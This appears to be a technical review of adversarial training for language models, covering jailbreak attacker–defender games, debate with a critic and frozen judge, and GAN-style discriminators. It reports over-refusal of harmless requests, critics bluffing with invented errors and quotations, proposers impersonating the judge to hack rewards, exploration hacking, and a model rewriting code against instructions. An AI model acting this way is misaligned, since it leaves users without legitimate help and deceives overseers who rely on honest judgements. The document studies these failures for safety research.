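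### Degenerate wins

A player can also win by doing something useless that happens to earn a high reward. In the simplest case, the defender earns a perfect score on harmful requests by refusing everything. Its attacker then fails every time, and both models stop receiving a signal from the attack reward.

To prevent this, AdvGRPO fills half of each defender batch with harmless requests. The helpfulness reward for them is $\mathcal H = a\,d/100$, where $a$ and $d$ again score relevance and detail. A defender that refuses everything now averages $(1+0)/2 = 0.5$, as does one that fully obeys every request, so a defender can do better only by distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. In the single runs, the defender's helpfulness on XSTest stayed at 95.6% with the smaller attacker and fell to 93.6% with the larger one. On WildJailbreak's harmless requests, which resemble attacks more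 closely, it fell from 99.2% to 95.6% with the smaller attacker and 88.8% with the larger one. The attacker never rewrites the harmless training requests, which may be why the defender became less helpful on harmless requests that look like attacks.

Training on harmless requests can prevent the collapse more easily than it can reverse it. If a defender already refuses 99% of these requests, about 92% of its groups of eight responses contain only refusals, and the defender learns nothing from those groups under GRPO. Tava's defender was instead trained with DPO, on pairs that included some matching the original model's answer to a harmless request against a refusal. These pairs supply the helpful answer, so the defender does not have to produce one by chance. Its refusals of harmless requests rose by at most two in 56.

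Paulus and colleagues rejected a zero-sum reward for AdvGame because it would give the attacker a degenerate win through gibberish. Gibberish is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer, so the attacker would win without finding anything that helps make the defender safer. To see how AdvGame's rewards remove this win, we can replace its pairwise comparisons with simplified scores of 0 and 1.

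| Request | Defender's reply | Defender | Attacker, zero-sum | Attacker, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Complies | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful | Deflects | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gibberish | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Complies | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Deflects | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless | Gibberish | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two attacker columns differ only in the gibberish rows, where both players now get nothing, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The case for this change rests more on incentives than on experiments. Self-RedTeam, which is zero-sum, produced a weaker defender than AdvGame, but the two also differ in several other ways.

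AdvGRPO has the reverse problem. Gibberish in reply to a harmful request is off-topic, so $a$ and $\mathcal A$ are both zero and the defender earns the full reward of 1. The harmless half of the batch discourages the defender from producing gibberish everywhere, but not from producing it only under attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues did block one trick of this kind. Switching languages could fool the judge, so the defender's reward is zero if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin.

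GPT-Red's prompt-injection tasks avoid both degenerate wins. A defender that refuses to work or produces gibberish doesn't complete its original task, and disrupting the defender isn't enough for the attacker to reach its own goal.

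## Debate: critics that win by misleading the judge

A discriminator that beats the generator every time is also right every time, because the samples it rejects really are generated. The generator may learn nothing from it, but it isn't misled. A debate critic, however, wins whenever the judge votes against the proposer, even if the judge is mistaken. If a critic learns to write in a way that makes the judge reject good and bad solutions alike, it can win almost every debate, and the trick keeps working because the judge is frozen.

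Let $J(s,c)$ be the share of the judge's votes that the proposer gets for solution $s$ after critique $c$. Against the strongest possible critic, the best solution to offer is

$$s^* = \arg\max_s \min_c J(s,c)$$

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proposed measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer, which here means whether $s^*$ is correct. It is correct if some correct solution keeps more votes than every wrong one when each faces its most damaging critique.

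Actual critics fall short of the strongest possible one, so it is easier to think in averages. The figures below are invented.

| The critic's behaviour | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Reward advantage of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out real errors | 90% | 40% | +0.5 |
| Blusters, and the judge always gives in | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Blusters, with less effect on correct solutions | 40% | 10% | +0.3 |
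| Blusters, with more effect on correct solutions | 20% | 30% | −0.1 |

In the second row, the proposer gets the same reward for every solution and stops learning, as in any completely lopsided game. The last row is worse because the proposer keeps learning. For example, careful solutions might be longer and give the critic more sentences to quibble with, in which case training would make wrong solutions more common.

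Kenton and colleagues track the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if its verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of correct solutions and $b$ of wrong ones, the usual formula can be rearranged to

$$\mathrm{MCC} = (a-b)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

where $p$ is the share of solutions that are correct and $q$ the share that the judge accepts. The first factor is the last column of the table, so the MCC is positive exactly when correct solutions earn more on average. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC as reward hacking, whichever player causes it.

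### Google DeepMind's experiment

The model in training was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. Flash Lite could solve about 67% of the validation problems on its own. The larger model started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it. This imitates a future in which each generation of models supervises the training of the next.

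Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two kinds of training that had no critic. In one, the judge read only the solution. In the other, a program checked the final answer against the correct one, which shows roughly how well training could go with a perfect judge.

In the debate runs, the algorithm picked one turn at random for each problem and sampled several versions of it, keeping the earlier turns fixed. It therefore compared each solution with others to the same problem, and each critique with others of the same solution. The researchers cut the learning rate by a factor of four to keep the two-player game stable.

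| Training | Runs | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, or only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent.

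The larger difference came after the peak. Without a critic, accuracy fell and the judge's MCC declined steadily even as the reward kept rising, whereas with a critic the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. Outside mathematics, there may be no correct answers with which to tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more useful than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

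When trained without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Proposers trained with a critic did not learn to do this, although they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

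Some of this persistence may reflect slower training. At a quarter of the learning rate, and with only half of each batch used for solutions, the proposer changes less in the same number of steps, so it would take longer to discover a trick. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how long accuracy would have lasted at the lower rate. The higher peak is somewhat harder to explain this way.

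Cross-play gives a rough idea of when learning stopped. Kenton and colleagues played each checkpoint against opponents from 5% of the run earlier and 5% later. The proposer improved consistently until about 40% of the way through the run, and the critic until about 25%. After that, neither reliably beat the other's neighbouring checkpoints, so the players had probably stopped improving and were not cycling, although the test could miss a slow cycle because it compared only nearby checkpoints.

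### What the critic learned

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. It learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped, which often convinced the judge, and to quibble over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles seldom won a majority of the eight votes, but even one or two votes raised the critic's reward.

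The default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and to criticize only errors that mattered. But the critic's reward favoured rejection in every case, and the critic followed the reward instead of the prompt. A critic with a more adversarial prompt ended up behaving the same way.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed the proposer to answer incorrectly. Its accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the same peak as before, presumably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. Training gave a critic instructed to mislead the judge less incentive to change. With a weakened judge, the critic claimed nonexistent arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting these claims.

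In an account of the work for a wider audience, Kenton and colleagues say the critic's dishonesty matters little in itself. Only the proposer's first answer is used in deployment, so the critic may lie as long as the pressure makes that answer better. But both roles share the same weights, so the model that later answers users has spent half its training learning to win as a critic, sometimes by bluffing. Kenton and colleagues also warn that rewarding a model for getting around its instructions could make it generally more willing to do so, and bluffing as a critic is not obviously an exception. Separate weights would avoid the problem but require twice the memory.

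### Word limits

These results depend on limiting the length of the critic's visible output. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. Accuracy then collapsed, so the remaining rewards were either too rare to learn from or, as in the last row of the invented table, no longer favoured correct solutions.

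The remedy was to state a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words in the prompt and subtract a penalty proportional to any excess. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit. All three limits gave similar peak accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy did not fall.

Like the slope limit on a Wasserstein critic, the word limit restricts the opponent so that its best strategy stays useful to the other player. But a theorem supports the slope limit, and no comparable result shows that a 150-word limit favors the truth. The word limit keeps the critic from exploiting one weakness of one judge, and even within it the critic turned to capital letters and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw.

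The 150-word limit also restricts honest criticism. Some errors in a long derivation take more than 150 words to explain, and a critic that can't explain them may do better with an accusation short enough to fit. Kenton and colleagues accept this drawback because they think players in debate training will probably learn to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or too hard to change. Either way, the result suggests that a critic can recognize an error and still have little success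 in convincing the judge of it, which makes training more likely to favor tricks.

### Weak judges and the last word

With the standard judge, a rebuttal by the proposer did not help. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. With this judge, the proposer alone did worst, adding a critic helped, and adding a critic followed by a rebuttal helped most, both for the judge's MCC and for accuracy. Accuracy with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was almost the same as with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

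The debates themselves were less impressive. The critic mostly bluffed when facing the weakened judge, making up quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer responded with bold type, capitals and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge returned to mathematical details in its short evaluations. This is likely because a rebuttal helps a correct solution more than a wrong one. A proposer can answer an invented quotation by pointing to what it actually wrote, but it has no equally good answer when the critic identifies a real error.

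In the basic game the critic always speaks last, which is an advantage because the proposer cannot reply. The critic also sees the solution before it writes, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible critique. Kenton and colleagues see some merit in this imbalance, since a solution that survives has passed a severe test.

In earlier debate training, neither side had the last word. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to argue about short stories. Two copies of the model defended different answers to a question over two rounds. They wrote at the same time in each round, so each saw only the other's earlier statements. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Debate training raised the judge's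 accuracy by four percentage points, but training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not raise it.

The debaters had to defend assigned answers, so that experiment could not show whether debate improves a model's own answers. Simultaneous turns are also hard to transfer fully to the proposer–critic game, because a critic has to read a solution before criticizing it. The closing statements could still be simultaneous.

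### Better solutions, worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a concurrent experiment that seems to contradict them. It used Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as proposer and critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The questions came from MATH, an older and easier set of competition problems. One version ended after the first critique, while in a longer version the proposer answered the critique and the critic then replied.

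The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training, and with the Llama judge both versions of debate did better than training without a critic. But the judge became less reliable, and in the longer version its agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer at first, then attacked in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer respond. With Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the same thing happened more slowly.

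Accuracy can rise under such a judge because the algorithm, like GRPO, compared each solution's reward with the average for the same problem. If the critic lowers every solution's reward by the same amount, the proposer's learning signal does not change.

The invented table shows how far the two measures can diverge. If 80% of solutions are correct and the critic moves from the first row to the third, the judge's agreement with the truth drops from 84% to 50%, yet a correct solution still earns 0.3 more than a wrong one. If the proposer then improves until 90% of its solutions are correct, agreement falls further to 45%, because the judge rejects most correct solutions and there are now more of them. A fall in agreement can therefore be partly due to better solutions.

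The two experiments also started from different positions. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they think this is why its trainers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to reason within the limit, which probably doesn't need as reliable a reward as learning harder mathematics. Accuracy also rose without a critic. Debate had no decline to prevent, so the experiment could show a critic misleading the judge but not a critic stopping a proposer from misleading it. The reported results come from only one random seed.

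The length limits also differed. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens, which can be more than 500 words, several times DeepMind's highest limit for a critique. This gave it far more room to exploit its judge, which was also much weaker.

### Which mistakes do more harm

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a reason to worry less about critics that mislead the judge than about proposers that do. If the judge accepts a wrong solution, the model learns that the flaw is acceptable, whereas rejecting a correct solution only withholds a reward.

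The argument holds as long as the critic withholds rewards fairly evenly. It fits the Qwen experiment, where correct solutions apparently kept enough of an advantage for accuracy to rise, but not DeepMind's runs without word limits, where accuracy collapsed. The finding that an opponent reduces reward hacking therefore applies to a restrained opponent. Without restraint, the critic exploited the judge in the proposer's place, and the solutions still got worse.

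People would not necessarily be safer judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates between models about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon, hidden fallacies or length. The rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, whether that side was right or wrong. The sample was too small to establish an effect for any single technique. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one model judge, so the figure applies to tricks that had already worked on a model judge, much as a trained critic's would have.

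Debate can still help people on balance. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues found that reading a debate raised human accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Nobody had trained these debaters to win, so the study doesn't show how human judges would do against a critic trained to persuade them.

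### Whether the critic needs to learn

Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that frozen critics, which cannot learn to mislead the judge, were no better than having no critic. They conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer.

The research group Arcadia Alignment reached a different result in 2026 without training any model. For each problem, it generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair. The researchers then imitated training by calculating what would happen if the proposer drew ten solutions at random and submitted the best-scoring one. The top five of the 50 solutions would make up $1-0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$ of submissions, compared with 10% without this selection.

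On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this loss of accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critiques as well made almost no difference, so an untrained critic seemed to provide nearly all the benefit. The main experiments covered only 28 problems, and the group does not rule out a small effect in either direction.

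The two results may be compatible. Selection only picks from solutions that the original model already writes, one problem at a time, whereas reinforcement learning can find a trick on one problem and apply it to all the others. When DeepMind trained the model on only a fifth of the problems, its gains in the judge's reward carried over to new problems better than its gains from verified answers did, which suggests that such tricks spread easily. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from question to question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A frozen critic might therefore handle an occasional misleading solution but not a proposer that has learned, over many problems, what this critic misses.

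Even a critic that has not been trained to win helps the judge only under certain conditions. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of debater and judge models on programming and logic puzzles. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, mostly by reducing the share of wrong solutions it accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, perhaps because these critics had not been trained to win and bluffed less.

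### What the theory assumes about equilibrium

The theoretical case for debate concerns the end point of training. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) say a developer must argue four things before relying on an AI research agent trained through debate: that training reached an approximate global equilibrium, that the agent makes few mistakes there, that continued training keeps it there during use, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining mistakes.

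If $V(A,B)$ is the proposer's average payoff when proposer $A$ meets critic $B$, the pair is in approximate global equilibrium when

$$\max_{A'} V(A',B) - \min_{B'} V(A,B') \le \alpha$$

for some small $\alpha$. The left side adds up what the two players could gain by switching to their best strategies, each against the other's present one. At a merely local equilibrium, a very different strategy might still do much better. A flat reward curve, or cross-play without further progress, is evidence only for a local equilibrium. DeepMind's plateau after 40% of the run is evidence of this weaker kind.

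Buhl and colleagues consider exploration hacking the main obstacle between the two. A model might avoid trying certain good arguments, for example to keep people from learning about them, and training can't reinforce what the model never tries. The sketch therefore needs guarantees that the model has explored every highly rewarded strategy, and nobody yet knows how to provide them. One suggestion is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward barely falls, there is less reason to suspect that the critic still hasn't tried its best arguments. This test is hard to interpret with a judge like Flash Lite, because the reward could also fall when the critic finds a new way to mislead the judge.

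The second claim, that the agent makes few mistakes at equilibrium, depends on the kind of errors the judge makes. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training and worry only about systematic ones. Suppose the judge accepts a correct solution 70% of the time. The average of eight votes has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/8} \approx 0.16$, and the average of 800 votes has one of 0.016. But if a critic's trick lowers the acceptance rate to 40%, the proposer loses 0.3 on average, however many votes the judge casts.

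In GAN training, the goal is to reach the ideal equilibrium, and the familiar failures keep training from getting there. In debate, the equilibrium is only as good as the judge. If a critic can get the judge to reject any solution by blustering, then blustering is its best strategy, and better convergence only makes training reach that outcome sooner.

### When the flaw is too hard to find

Even with a perfect judge, a dishonest proposer can split a false claim into parts so that one part must be wrong but neither player can tell which. For example, it could claim that a large number is prime, divide all possible factors into ten ranges, and claim that each range contains none. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, but finding a factor may be practically impossible, so the critic doesn't know which range to attack.

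*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The proposer, called the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and asserts that its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a claim small enough for a person to check. In the example, the estimator can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to be the one. It is then certain that the overall claim is false, but gives each range a 90% probability of containing no factor. A prover that also can't find the factor has no reliable way to show that any of these estimates is wrong.

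An honest prover must also be able to win, which requires a stable argument. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, so a smaller $\rho$ means a more robust argument. A claim that most studies support a drug has $\rho = 4$ if two thirds of them do, while a claim that needs all ten of its parts to be true has $\rho = 10$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected this definition in July 2026 after finding an error in the original theorem. If no stable argument exists, the prover loses even when it is right, which makes the method less useful but doesn't reward false claims.

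The theorem covers leader–follower equilibria, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator gives its best reply. If the prover can almost always find a stable argument whose parts it can answer, then at any such equilibrium it answers wrongly less than $5\varepsilon$ of the time. Here $\varepsilon$ now sets how closely training must approach the ideal.

The guarantee leaves little room for judging errors. With $d$ levels of subclaims, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, which for $\rho = 4$ and three levels is $1/256$. The theorem assumes the final human judgement is always correct. Under the strategy in the proof, a wrong final judgement can reduce an honest prover's payoff by a full point, so more than one such error in 256 debates could eliminate the payoff that is supposed to make honesty worthwhile.

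Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against a near-best reply. Wasserstein GANs use a similar schedule for the critic and generator. The schedule is reasonable when the opponent can only state probabilities, because that leaves little room for rhetoric. In free-form debate, it would give the critic more time to learn what misleads the judge, and DeepMind's runs needed a weaker critic.

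Restricting the opponent to probabilities may not be enough either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents on prover–estimator games and found that they settled on degenerate strategies. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, while others reached equilibria in which the exchange conveyed no useful information. Extra estimator updates might stop the exploitation by correcting those weaknesses, but they would not help at an uninformative equilibrium, where the estimator has nothing to gain by changing.

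## Keeping a trained discriminator informative: penalties, bounded rewards and stored samples

A GAN's discriminator keeps learning, so it can unlearn mistakes that a frozen debate judge would repeat. Without restraint, though, it may stop giving the generator a useful signal. Regularization counters this by limiting the functions the discriminator can learn. Researchers developed the main methods for images. A few groups have since trained language models against a discriminator that keeps learning, the closest language-model training comes to a GAN.

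### What the penalties constrain

Most of the methods limit how quickly the score can change. A discriminator $D$ satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant $K$ if, for any two inputs,

$$|D(x)-D(y)| \le K\,\|x-y\|$$

With $K=1$ this is the slope limit of the Wasserstein critic, which rules out a cliff in the score between two nearly identical pictures.

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou enforced the limit by weight clipping. After each update, the algorithm resets any weight outside a small interval, such as −0.01 to 0.01, to the nearest endpoint. This bounds the slope, but how tightly depends on the network. Ignoring the nonlinear steps between layers, a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs can pass on a change in its input at full size if all 10,000 weights equal 0.01. If each weight is randomly 0.01 or −0.01, the layer can pass on at most about a fifth of the change. Ten such random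 layers shrink a change to about a ten-millionth of its size or less, which leaves the generator almost no gradient. If the interval were twice as wide and every weight equaled 0.02, ten layers could magnify a change about a thousandfold.

Spectral normalization, which Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, controls this gain directly. It divides each weight matrix $W$ by its largest singular value $\sigma(W)$, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. This prevents each layer, and with common activation functions the whole network, from magnifying a change in its input.

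The WGAN-GP penalty of Ishaan Gulrajani and colleagues (2017) leaves the weights alone and adds a cost to the loss instead:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla D(\tilde x)\|-1)^2\big], \qquad \tilde x = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)y$$

Here $x$ is a real sample, $y$ a generated one and $\alpha$ a random number between 0 and 1, so the algorithm measures the slope at random points on the lines between real and generated samples. The penalty also applies to slopes below 1. It therefore keeps the discriminator sloped even when the generator matches the data, and the slope pushes the generator away. In the Dirac-GAN, the penalty would hold the slope near 1 or −1 even when the generator is exactly on target.

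Zero-centred penalties aim for a slope of 0. The one that Mescheder and colleagues analyzed, now usually called $R_1$, applies to real samples, and its twin $R_2$ applies to generated ones:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\|\nabla D(x)\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\|\nabla D(x)\|^2$$

Both penalties measure the discriminator's slope only at the samples, so a discriminator that is flat at every sample and drops sharply in between incurs no penalty. Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019) argued in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* that ordinary training pushes discriminators towards this shape. The real and generated samples in a training set never coincide, even if their distributions are identical, so a large discriminator can memorize which is which. If its scores for two pictures 0.01 apart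 differ by 0.5, the slope somewhere between them is at least 50. A generated sample that falls where the slope is this steep has a gradient large enough to outweigh the rest of its batch. The update then moves many samples towards the same real picture, which looks like mode collapse.

Their own penalty averages the squared slope along a path from the generated sample to the real one. Suppose the score has to rise by $\Delta$ over a distance $d$. With an even slope, the penalty is $\Delta^2/d^2$. If the whole rise happens within a width $w$, the slope is $\Delta/w$ on a fraction $w/d$ of the path and zero elsewhere. The penalty is then $\Delta^2/(wd)$, which is $d/w$ times as large, or 100 times if the rise takes up a hundredth of the path.

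| Method | What it restrains | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | The size of each weight | Everywhere, with a slope limit that varies from network to network |
| Spectral normalization | The gain of each layer | Everywhere |
| WGAN-GP | Departures from a slope of 1 | Random points between real and generated samples |
| $R_1$ | Any slope | Real samples |
| $R_2$ | Any slope | Generated samples |
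| Path penalty (Thanh-Tung and colleagues) | Any slope | Along paths between real and generated samples |

### R3GAN: fewer tricks and a better loss

Image GANs accumulated many additional tricks over the years, and Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, set out to show that a well-behaved loss makes them unnecessary. Their model, R3GAN, combines $R_1$ and $R_2$ with a relativistic loss, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau had proposed in 2018. If a high score means "real", the discriminator tries to lower

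$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1+e^{-(D(x)-D(G(z)))}\big)\big]$$

and the generator tries to raise it. With the ordinary loss, a single boundary between all real and all generated samples can be enough for the discriminator, and the generator can respond by moving everything barely across that boundary at one place. The relativistic loss scores each generated sample relative to a real one. According to Huang and colleagues, this maintains a boundary near every real sample, so a generator that ignores part of the data still has something to gain by covering it.

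They tested the two ingredients separately on Stacked MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 1,000 equally common kinds of image.

| Loss | Penalties | Kinds of image produced |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 |
| Ordinary | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 |
| Relativistic | $R_1$ only | Training diverged |
| Ordinary | $R_1$ only | Training diverged |

The penalties stopped the divergence and the relativistic loss restored the missing modes, so instability and mode collapse needed separate remedies here. Training with $R_1$ alone failed, which does not contradict the convergence proof by Mescheder and colleagues because that proof covers only training that starts near equilibrium. Early in training, the generated samples are far from the real ones, and $R_1$ has little effect there. In the failed runs, the discriminator's gradient exploded at the generated samples.

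Using photographs of faces, Huang and colleagues started from StyleGAN2, a standard image GAN, and removed its special features, including a later form of minibatch discrimination. This worsened its FID, a distance between the statistics of real and generated images (lower is better), from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss improved FID only to 11.65, and modern network designs then brought it to 7.05. With full training, the resulting model, R3GAN, reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Most of the improvement therefore came from the networks. Huang and colleagues justify the loss by arguing that it made training stable enough to replace the old networks.

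That is good evidence that much of the instability of GANs could be fixed, at least at this scale. Huang and colleagues did not test ImageNet's varied photographs above 64 by 64 pixels or text-to-image generation, and their theorem applies only near equilibrium.

### A discriminator for text, frozen or learning

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, built a GAN-like system for distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to imitate a teacher. They had only the teacher's answers, not its token probabilities. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In their method, generative adversarial distillation, the discriminator is a copy of the student with an added output that gives each answer a single score. For a teacher's answer $y_T$ and a student's answer $y_S$ to the same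 prompt, it learns to lower

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(D(y_T)-D(y_S))}\big)$$

This loss has the same form as R3GAN's, with the teacher's answer in place of the real image. The student learns by GRPO, with $D(y_S)$ as its reward.

Chi and colleagues compared a fixed discriminator with one that keeps learning. For the fixed version, they first trained a student on the teacher's answers and froze it. They then trained a discriminator on the student's output for two passes through the data and used it as a reward without updating it further. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, whereas the teacher's averaged about 330 on the main test set. A student trained alongside its discriminator did not break down in this way during a run of about 2,400 steps, roughly two thirds of them adversarial.

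The co-trained 14-billion-parameter student's answers still grew longer, averaging 439 tokens on the same test set, up from 322 before distillation. Chi and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to evaluate partly by whether its answers had an acceptable length. Continuing to train the discriminator evidently kept the drift in length small, but may not have removed it.

The other experiments varied the discriminator's training. GPT-4o produced the scores below by comparing each answer with a reference answer of its own. A score of 50 means equal quality.

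| Student | Version | Main test set | Three other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Supervised imitation only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| 7 billion | Full method | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7 billion | No warm-up for the student | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 7 billion | No warm-up for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| 7 billion | Discriminator twice as large | 50.5 | 49.9 |
| 3 billion | Supervised imitation only | 47.5 | 46.2 |
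| 3 billion | Full method | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3 billion | Ordinary discriminator loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| 3 billion | Discriminator more than twice as large | 47.8 | 46.9 |

In the full method, the student and the discriminator both warm up on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data before adversarial training begins. When the discriminator skipped this warm-up, the method did no better than supervised imitation. The student had already learned much from the teacher by then, and the untrained discriminator could not give it useful feedback. In GANs the imbalance usually runs the other way, with a discriminator that is too strong for the generator.

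The pairwise loss helped, as pairwise judgments did in AdvGame. A plausible reason here is that an ordinary discriminator has to learn a single threshold that separates teacher from student on every prompt, which is unnecessary because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. It is unclear whether the loss also prevents mode collapse in text, as it did with the digits. In a toy experiment by Chi and colleagues, the student concentrated on the part of the teacher's output it could reach, while supervised imitation spread over all of it. That student could produce only a single bell curve, so the experiment is weak evidence about large models.

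### VARL: correctness times resemblance

A discriminator that only rewards imitation has no direct way of rewarding a correct answer. VARL, a method that Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, developed at MIT, adds a discriminator to tasks where a program or a judge can already check the result. The reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ is correct}]\cdot D(\phi(y),x)$$

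The first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer gets no reward even if it looks human. The second is the discriminator's estimated probability that $y$ is one of the demonstrations, which are usually human work. The function $\phi$ selects the discriminator's input, such as the finished code without the reasoning that led to it.

With the plain probability $D$ as the reward, a correct answer always earns between 0 and 1, and about 1/2 if the model's correct answers look just like the demonstrations. A wrong answer earns 0. Some imitation methods instead use the log-odds, $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, which can be negative. A correct answer with $D = 0.1$ would then earn about −2.2, less than a wrong answer, and the model would learn to give wrong answers.

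Damani and colleagues keep the discriminator useful in four ways. It trains alone for 20 steps before the generator's first update. It learns only from answers that passed the check, because otherwise it could succeed simply by recognizing wrong ones. In each batch, half of the model-written answers come from a store of recent passing answers and half from a random sample of all passing answers since the start, to guard against forgetting. The algorithm updates the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%.

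In the first task, Qwen2.5-7B repaired faulty Python programs. VARL raised the share of working repairs from 50% to 65%. Training on correctness alone produced about as many working repairs, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. VARL's repairs changed about as much code as human ones. When Damani and colleagues trained with the discriminator alone, the repairs stayed small, but the share that worked did not increase.

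The second task was story writing with Llama 3.1 8B, where "correct" meant that a judge model preferred the story to a human one. A stronger judge, GPT-5.5, preferred VARL's stories to human stories 22% of the time, up from 2% before training. Training on the judge's reward alone gave a slightly higher win rate but a much narrower range of stories. More than half of these had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other sources.

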